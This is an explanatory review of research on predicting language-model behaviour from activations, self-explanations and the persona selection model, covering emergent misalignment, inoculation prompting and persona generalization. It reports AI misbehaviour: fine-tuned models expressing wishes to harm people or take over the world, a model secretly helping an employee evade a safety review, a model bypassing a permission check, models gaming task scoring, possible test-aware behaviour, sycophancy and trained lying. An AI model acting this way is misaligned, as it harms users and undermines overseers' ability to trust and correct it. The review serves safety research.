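A correctness probe did best on ordinary prompts but lost most of its accuracy when the currency sign changed, so performance on ordinary prompts was a poor basis for choosing a method. The probe on the causal variables also lost most of its accuracy, even though it reads activations from the right place, so knowing where a variable is isn't enough. Counterfactual simulation also uses knowledge of what the variable does, and that knowledge seems to be what carried over to the new currency sign.

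Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 altered tasks, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain in AUC-ROC of 13.84% over earlier methods. Another method did better on a task in which the model was instructed not to discuss Harry Potter. When the passages in the questions were longer than usual, a confidence score outperformed counterfactual simulation, 0.931 to 0.860.

Another experiment varied the size of the disruption. The model had to complete a list by naming a city's country, after two examples that both used cities from one country. When those cities were Vietnamese, the model got 89% of the other cities right, and a confidence score and counterfactual simulation both predicted its errors with an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. When they were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.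 Counterfactual simulation, the mechanistic method, was the only one of the two whose predictions were stable in Woodward's sense across these background conditions.

The advantage is much smaller when researchers know little about the mechanism. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from abstract algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues could model only the format, using a variable for the position of the chosen option, and not how the network works out the answers. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, while a simple confidence score reached 0.810. When the researchers added a distracting fifth option ("The correct answer is A"), counterfactual simulation did better, but only by 0.810 to 0.770.

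Variables generally predicted errors better the more often interchange interventions on them gave the expected answer. But some variables in early layers passed almost every interchange test and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

Observing a model's internal activity, without intervening on it, may sometimes be enough to predict its behaviour. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether parentheses balance, using examples that fitted more than one rule. They could predict how the models would treat unfamiliar inputs just by observing attention patterns. This was a toy task, so the finding doesn't undermine the results for Llama.

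### Predicting edits to real conversations

Most conversations with a language model have no known causal model with variables like P and Q. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether reading a model's activations helps explain its behaviour when nobody knows in advance what drives it. They judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related but different inputs. This is close to Woodward's demand that explanations answer "what if things had been different?", but it covers only changes to the prompt.

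Testing this requires many behaviours with known causes. Karvonen and colleagues, in a project at the Anthropic Fellows Program, built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
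3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find out what drives the behaviour. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misdescribed the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically treating "max" as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma misdescribed the range in only 1 of 30 answers.

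Further edits narrowed down the cause. The names "upper" and "lower" still produced the error in about 57% of answers. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, and adding a comment that explained what the two parameters really did only reduced the error rate to 73%. The names seem to have influenced the answers more than the arithmetic did, since Gemma often traced the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range.

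To turn such experiments into a test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. The false claims came from hypotheses the investigator had thought worth testing, so they weren't obviously false. After filtering out vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't replicate, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

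A predictor model then read the original transcript and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions, put in ordinary language, about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder is trained to write a free-form description of an activation.
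- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at each chosen position, with a short description of each.

The table gives each predictor's AUC-ROC, the chance that the predictor assigned a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
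| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. More tool calls and more token positions made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

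### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did influence the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to the tools' outputs, which hardly ever include a statement that the part of the prompt an edit would change causes the behaviour. The outputs nearly always describe both, but both are usually visible in the transcript already. For 479 true claims, a judge model searched the autoencoder's descriptions for such causal statements and found them for three (0.6%). When the judge read the descriptions for every token rather than only those the predictor had chosen, the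 figure was still only 1.2%.

Weaker hints were common but improved prediction little. The judge found at least one description supporting the claimed link for 47% of true claims and for 30% of false ones. Adding the frequency of such hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC-ROC by 0.001.

One example shows how the autoencoder can mislead the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about generating examples of famous streamers. Because xQc is a famous streamer, they seemed to explain the lookup, and the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may well have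 been accurate about what the activations represented, but they gave the wrong idea of where the name had come from.

In another case, the descriptions helped. A user pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. The predictor initially thought this explanation depended on the surrounding code. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation and never mentioned decompiled code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. The predictor raised its probability that Gemma would explain the expression the same way on its own from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did.

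When explaining a single known behaviour, a good guess may be easy to come by, and the hard part is telling which guess is right. This weakens the objection that such tools are meant for suggesting hypotheses rather than choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

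### How far the result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. Developers usually apply these tools to more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool whoever grades it, and the network may represent such behaviour more clearly. Still, failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes gives little reason to trust the tools in cases that are harder to check.

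They also note that anyone who can sample from the model can run the edited prompt. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $2 in calls to Opus, so there is rarely a reason to predict the effect of such an edit from activations. Tools that read activations would be more valuable where no one can run the edit. A co-author gives an example in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. A model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. To check this by changing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm and contains no sign of being a test, which is very hard to write. The co-author saw the null result as evidence against the tools but not as a test of their most promising use.

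Developers rely on activation readings in such cases. For example, a developer might report that a new model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it regarded the bypass as illegitimate, which is a claim about an intervention. They recommend treating such conclusions as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

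### Why the two studies are compatible

Huang and colleagues found that internal activity predicted the effects of altered prompts better than the alternatives did, while Karvonen and colleagues found that it did not improve predictions beyond what a transcript allowed. The two studies used internal activity differently. In the price task, researchers proposed a causal model, located its variables in the internal activity, and confirmed by swapping them that they affected the answer. They had therefore established the link between internal activity and behaviour before making predictions. The CHIVE predictors were given descriptions of activations and had to guess the link.

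Huang and colleagues also had access to more information than the CHIVE predictors, because counterfactual simulation runs the model on the altered prompt and examines the resulting activations. The CHIVE predictors could read only the activations from the original prompt and had to infer what the model would do on the altered one. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out patching and steering because these would come close to running the altered prompt itself, so their result isn't evidence against methods that intervene. They leave open whether better tools could find the causal link in the activations or whether finding it requires studying the weights.

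The questions also differed. Huang and colleagues predicted whether answers would be right on five tasks with a fixed structure. Applying their method to randomNum would mean proposing a causal model of how Gemma describes the ranges of functions, locating its variables and testing them, then doing the same for the Twitch channel. That might be worthwhile for someone who runs one task millions of times, but for a one-off oddity in a conversation, it would take far more work than editing the prompt.

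Neither study compared mechanisms with a persona label. CHIVE compared them with a capable model reading a transcript. That model could use any theory, including ideas about Gemma's character, but CHIVE didn't give it a character description or measure what one would add. The model's AUC-ROC of 0.81 shows that a well-informed reader can predict the effects of many edits without looking inside the network, but not whether it did so by reasoning about traits.

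Some CHIVE cases suggest that broad traits would have been little help. Calling Gemma careless fits its mistake about randomNum, but gives no reason to expect the mistake to nearly vanish when the parameters are called "a" and "b". Saying that Gemma is misled by names that suggest a range does predict this, but that is a regularity about inputs and outputs. In another case, a model secretly helped an employee get around a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a system prompt line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone predicting from the word "honest" would probably have expected the opposite. These are selected examples, however. A proper test would write a short character description from a model's other conversations, give it to the predictor with the transcript, and check whether the predictor's score rises.

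### Training a model to predict itself

The target model might predict its own behaviour better than an outside reader can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 CHIVE claims about itself, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After one of its own answers, each model was shown a proposed edit and had to say whether the edit would change the behaviour.

Both models improved substantially on behaviours that weren't in the training data, including some from a different source of conversations. Their AUC-ROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when Opus was given the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims they did slightly better than Opus, mainly because of behaviours with vague causes, such as a story's details combining to make a certain name more likely. Training on a particular model's behaviour seems to help most when there is no clear cause to reason about.

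The training also carried over to a different kind of task. Users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and stated their own opinion, and the model had to say whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model ranked the cases better after training but still said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. A developer would have to correct for this bias towards no before using its answers.

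Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such results meant that the models had learned to inspect their own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. A model that can use internal information unavailable to the other model should predict itself better than the other does, but neither did. The models therefore probably learned regularities in the target's behaviour, which another model could learn equally well from the same data. The researchers suggest that with more training data, once both models have learned those regularities, each might still predict itself better than the other does.

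### Self-explanations as predictors

A model's explanation of its own answer can also help someone predict its other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A predictor model then guessed the first model's answer for a similar profile that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The study used five predictor models and 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets.

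Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% of the time with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations reduced a predictor's errors by about a third, counting any new errors they caused. Randomness in the models' answers makes a gain of 100% impossible, but it accounts for less than half of the shortfall. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

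Part of the benefit seems to come from self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the replacements still produced gains of 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could have supplied, such as which symptoms point to heart disease.

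Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A stated principle is a persona-level description of the kind that Dennett's intentional stance relies on, and this one failed to predict the model's choice after a change that it implied was irrelevant. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, and predicting diabetes had the highest, at 42.8%.

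Karvonen and colleagues gave untrained Qwen models' self-explanations to five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and none of the predictors predicted CHIVE's open-ended behaviours better. They then trained the Qwen models on the investigators' explanations. The new self-explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the Qwen models confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

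The kind of task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A patient's profile lists everything that could matter, so a useful explanation only has to pick out the features that did. In an open-ended prompt, the cause may be something nobody would think of as a reason. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was also first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

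## Predicting what fine-tuning changes from the character it suggests

The effects of fine-tuning are harder to check than those of editing a prompt, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions that nobody thinks to ask afterwards. Developers would therefore like to predict these changes from the training data. The persona selection model offers a rule for doing so, and the rule explains several results that otherwise look bizarre. But much of the evidence for it consists of explanations of results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones.

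### The rule

When a model is trained to answer an input x with an output y, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what sort of character would give that answer, and expecting the training to make the Assistant more like that character.

The formal version treats training examples as evidence. A base model has learned a distribution over characters that the Assistant might turn out to be, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each example raises the weight of the characters that would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the earlier part of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears. In the form of Bayes' rule, the update is

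P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose a user asks for ordinary code and the training answer contains a security hole. Suppose also that a competent programmer would write such an answer 1% of the time, a careless one 30% and a malicious one 90%.

| Character | Weight before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 18% | 0.4% |
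| Careless | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Malicious | 2% | 35% | 69% |

The rule predicts malice here because malice explains the answers best. If careless programmers also left holes 90% of the time, carelessness would stay four times as likely as malice no matter how many examples followed, and the rule would predict sloppy work instead. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real model, so two people can apply the rule to the same dataset and make different predictions.

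Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is new. In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that models trained to predict text come to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described such models as simulators that can run many characters. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots' replies as role play.

On a stricter view, fine-tuning is only conditioning on evidence. The fine-tuned model still just predicts text, and training has only changed the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about who is writing. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong, and mention evidence that small models can acquire chess abilities from scratch during fine-tuning. The stricter view is easier to test, because if examples act only as evidence, the same examples should suggest the same character whichever layers the training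 changes.

### An early test on true and false answers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) built on Andreas's idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, before anyone had reported emergent misalignment. They hypothesised that some internet sources are reliable on many subjects and share features such as a formal style, so a model learns a truthful persona that applies across subjects. If so, training a model on true answers about some topics should make it more truthful about unrelated ones.

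"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on 164 other questions from the set. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia also lowered it, to 24%, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement.

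The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned just to say "no" more often, which would raise its TruthfulQA score because many of the questions rest on a false premise. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered the figure to 31%. The 74% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a truthful character that extends beyond one test.

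Joshi and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing, though it used tiny models, trained from scratch on arithmetic attributed to invented agents. In one version of the data, some agents were right about almost every operation and others were wrong about almost every one. In the other version, each agent was right about a different set of operations. Only the models trained on the first version, which contained a group of generally truthful agents, extended an agent's truthfulness to operations they had never seen it use. The two versions differ in how traits go together in the training text, which is the cause proposed in the persona account.

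### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of pre-registered questions. The 6% figure is the better guide to how the model would answer a new question, because the researchers fixed those questions in advance and so could not favour ones that happened to produce striking answers.

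The rule explains the direction of the change. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on such code raises the weight of those characters. The small size of the effect is harder to explain. In the invented table, two examples put 69% of the weight on malice, but most of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless after training on thousands of real examples. A defender of the rule can reply that even malicious people answer most questions normally, or that much of the weight went to a character who sabotages code but is otherwise pleasant. Both replies are reasonable, but they show that the rule doesn't predict how far a change will spread.

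Betley and colleagues also ran a control, which Nadaf regards as defining the phenomenon. They fine-tuned a model on nearly identical vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. In terms of the table, a competent teacher would write insecure code for such a class as readily as a malicious one, so the examples do little to distinguish the two. Among the original results, this is the best evidence for the rule because the control changes what an answer implies about its author while leaving the answer almost unchanged.

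### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed a general method that works in much the same way. They add a short system prompt asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, fine-tune the model, and then test it without that prompt. In a simple case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish.", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals.

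The next experiments used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that game the way a task is scored, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that described code with subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

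Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. The comparison fits a prompt in which the user asks for insecure code, but it fits "You are a malicious, evil assistant" less well. The users in those examples still wanted ordinary code, and an assistant that harms them because its system prompt describes it as evil doesn't look benign. Someone who applied the rule beforehand might well have expected the second prompt to help only a little, or to make matters worse.

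Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. Fine-tuning pushes the model to make each answer more probable, and the push weakens as the answer becomes more likely. For a single token with probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a prompt raises p from 0.05 to 0.80, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.20, and training changes the model's general behaviour less. This explanation applies equally to training a model to answer in Spanish and training it to be malicious, and it doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions.

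They also taught a small Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. "You are Alice." worked less well against capitals, for no obvious reason. The two explanations are hard to separate, because if a character would have given an answer anyway, that answer is also unsurprising. But the Spanish and capitals results suggest that the character account describes a special case of something broader.

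Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with system prompts that only mentioned writing code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that inoculation can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training examples. Developers who use inoculation should therefore also test the model on such prompts.

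### Explained afterwards or predicted in advance

Marks and colleagues published their model in February 2026, when emergent misalignment, its educational control and inoculation prompting were already known. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The rule fits these results, which is some evidence for it because many accounts wouldn't fit them at all, but it didn't predict them in advance.

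One way to judge such an explanation is to ask whether the rule would have predicted the result before the experiment. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states. The rule would have predicted this, because somebody who uses those names probably lived at that time and would also give dated answers on subjects other than birds. However, the result can be predicted equally well from a date, without a character, since a model that treated the whole conversation as an old document would make the same mistake about the number of states.

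The rule does worse on the dataset of unpopular tastes. In a typical example, the user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the answer is out-of-tune recorder solos. Most people would take the speaker for an eccentric or a joker and predict more odd opinions. Instead, Tan and colleagues' model became broadly misaligned. They suggest that the model perceives malign intent in these answers, which might be true, but few people would have guessed it from reading the data. Strictly, the rule concerns the character that the model associates with an answer, and people may be poor judges of that.

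Similarly, the persona account doesn't predict whether a model that behaves harmfully will describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of narrowly bad data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified as aligned AI systems. The persona account can accommodate both results, since villains often claim to be good, and Marks and colleagues explicitly don't assume a single coherent persona.

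Experiments that teach the model about a character before fine-tuning come closer to prediction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities. In one example it gives, researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about a reward-seeking AI, then fine-tuned it on some of the traits those documents described. Other traits from the documents appeared too. The researchers knew in advance which traits belonged together, so the result could have proved them wrong.

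In another example, the "persona" was only a set of passwords. After fine-tuning on some of them, the model also produced the others. Passwords have no personality, so the result could be predicted only from which outputs had occurred together in earlier training. Character may help with prediction for the same reason, since some traits occur together in human writing and people have a rough sense of which ones. That sense will be less helpful where a model has learned associations that people don't share.

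Marks and colleagues also make testable predictions. To keep a system prompt confidential, developers could train a model to claim that it doesn't know the prompt, or to reply that it can't reveal it. Both answers protect the prompt, but the first is a lie, so the rule predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. A good test would compare this prediction with one made without considering character.

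### Similarity to the training data as a rival

Li and colleagues offer such a forecast. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and calculated how far its activations on each of 822 test prompts were from that average. The test prompts came from real conversations and left room for a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful its answers were.

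Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73, so more distant prompts tended to draw less harmful answers. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. These figures describe groups of up to 20 prompts at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so the method would predict a single answer less well. When Li and colleagues made small changes to the wording, by paraphrasing questions or adding random tokens, distance barely predicted how harmfulness would change.

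This method uses distance, which is available before fine-tuning, to predict which prompts will be affected most. It doesn't predict what the effect will be, and someone has to know already that the data teach harmful behaviour. The persona rule uses the suggested character to give some idea of the kind of behaviour to expect, but not of where it will appear, so a developer could sensibly use both.

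Li and colleagues argue that their results refute the idea of a general evil persona. They compared four fine-tuned models with the original versions of the same models, prompted to act evil. Harmfulness fell with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.75, but hardly at all in the prompted ones, at −0.08. The second average combines very different results, including +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for an OLMo model, which is about the same as OLMo's figure after fine-tuning. The comparison counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to one evil character everywhere. Marks and colleagues hold the weaker view that the context affects which character appears, which is compatible with a character appearing more often near the training data.

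The format of the data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. For the taste in recorder solos, they had the model write a function called preferred_music_style that returned the same answer. Misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5% when the data was in code format rather than advice format. Similarity explains this easily, because the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. The persona rule could also explain it, if a strange string inside a function is weaker evidence about the speaker than the same words in conversation, but that explanation would have been hard to come up with beforehand.

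In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned texts written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. The persona rule explains this more naturally, because an unpleasant answer in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant rather than about the author of an essay. But questions and answers are also closer in format to the test, which makes it harder to use this result to choose between the accounts.

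### A law for how far a trait spreads

Neither account predicts how often a trait will appear outside the training domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a formula that often does. They fine-tuned five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama-3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. Some training sets contained unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others contained sycophantic answers about law or medicine. After each of many runs with different settings, a judge model counted how often the trait appeared in the training domain and in other domains, such as cooking or home repairs.

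The formula uses the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For each pair of domains,

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The slope β measures how quickly the trait spreads to the other domain as the model learns it in the first, and α is the line's value when the in-domain rate is 50%. When Mukherjee and colleagues plotted all five models together, a single line accounted for at least 90% of the variation between runs (R² ≥ 0.9) in each of 14 pairs of domains.

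They also tried a harder test, fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth from its in-domain rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so the predictions for unsafe advice weren't much further out despite the lower score. But in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the average. OLMo-3 was an exception to the shared pattern. Its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models' ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

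A developer can use the law only after a training run, because it requires the finished model's in-domain rate. Calibrating the line also requires earlier models. The law is useful for estimating how a fine-tuned model will behave in an untested domain from its measured behaviour in another.

The law also does not show that characters cause the spread. It is a behavioural regularity about traits, not an account of a character. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar lines for accuracy on reading-comprehension questions, where no persona is involved, and earlier researchers had found them for classifiers.

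The rates depend heavily on the judge. The study's main judge classified 25.4% of the 547,156 answers as unsafe, while a judge using Betley and colleagues' criteria classified 4.3% of the same answers that way. The slopes were fairly similar under both judges, so the law holds under either one, but the rates are not directly comparable with the 20% and 6% for insecure code.

### Where the law stops holding

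Changing the learning rate, the length of training, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the rank of a low-rank adapter mostly moves a model along the same line. In the larger Qwen model, switching between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning or changing the weight decay altered the line's slope by at most 0.13. Lowering the learning rate to stop unsafe advice from spreading will therefore mostly produce a model that has learned less of it everywhere.

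The choice of layers has a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 if those were the first three layers and 0.37 if they were the last three. To see what this difference means, assume an intercept α of −0.5 for both lines. That value is invented and the real intercepts may differ. At an in-domain rate of 97.7%, the formula gives

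first three layers: −0.5 + 0.63 × 2 = 0.76, or about 78%
last three layers: −0.5 + 0.37 × 2 = 0.24, or about 59%

| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe advice on home repairs, first three layers trained | Unsafe advice on home repairs, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 97.7% | 78% | 59% |

Under this assumption, training the last layers limits the spread only once the model gives unsafe medical advice more than half the time. Below that point it makes the spread slightly worse.

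In the actual runs, the effect of training the last layers similarly depended on how well the model had learned the trait. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. In comparisons where both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

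These results count against the stricter view that fine-tuning is conditioning on evidence. The models were trained on the same examples and learned them about equally well, so the evidence about the Assistant's character was the same. Yet the trait spread much further in some models than in others. The looser persona selection model is compatible with these results, but predictions based on the character alone will miss the difference between models.

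Whether the first or the last layers were trained, the rate of sycophancy in other domains was roughly equal to the rate in the training domain. A model that learned to flatter people about law flattered them about finance to a similar degree, which seems to support the persona label. A simpler explanation may be that the domains share a format, since the published examples from both sycophancy training sets have the user give a name and then state a mistaken belief. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that a shared format can matter a great deal.

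### The told copy

These accounts leave open whether training does anything that reading the same material wouldn't do. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a control to test this, called a told copy. It is the model from before training, with the training examples or a description of the training in its prompt. Researchers keep this material in the prompt while they run the same tests they ran on the trained model.

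Schulz and Scheuber designed the control for claims that a model has something like anxiety or helplessness, but it applies equally well to emergent misalignment. The copy would read coding requests and the insecure answers to them, then answer the unrelated questions.

| Result for the told copy | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|
| It becomes misaligned in the same way | The effect of training can't be distinguished from the effect of a description |
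| It doesn't, but it can use such descriptions on another task | Training produced something that these descriptions did not |
| It doesn't, and it can't use such descriptions on another task either | Nothing, because the model may be too weak to use any description |

The control also offers a way around the problem with the recorder solos. People are bad at guessing which character a model will associate with an answer, but a told copy shows how the model itself behaves after reading the examples. If the copy became misaligned after reading about strange tastes in music, the persona rule could have predicted the surprising result after all, using the model instead of a human judge. Running the educational version alongside the insecure one would show whether reading also reproduces the difference between them. Thousands of examples may not fit in a prompt. Researchers would then have to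 use a sample or a summary, which would make a negative result less informative.

None of the 43 published studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited used a told copy. Li and colleagues came fairly close by showing models eight evil answers before testing them, but those answers displayed the evil behaviour directly. A told copy would have to infer that behaviour from insecure code, and this inference is the step in dispute.

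A negative result wouldn't rule out a persona. Training might strengthen a character that the model learned from text even if reading the examples doesn't bring it out. Schulz and Scheuber therefore recommend testing the persona separately. One way is to tell a copy of the model that hasn't been fine-tuned to act the character and see whether it shows the same change. Li and colleagues did roughly this with their evil prompt. It produced many harmful answers, but in most of the models their pattern differed from the one fine-tuning produced. The other way is to find the internal feature that corresponds to the character, remove it, and see whether the misalignment disappears too.

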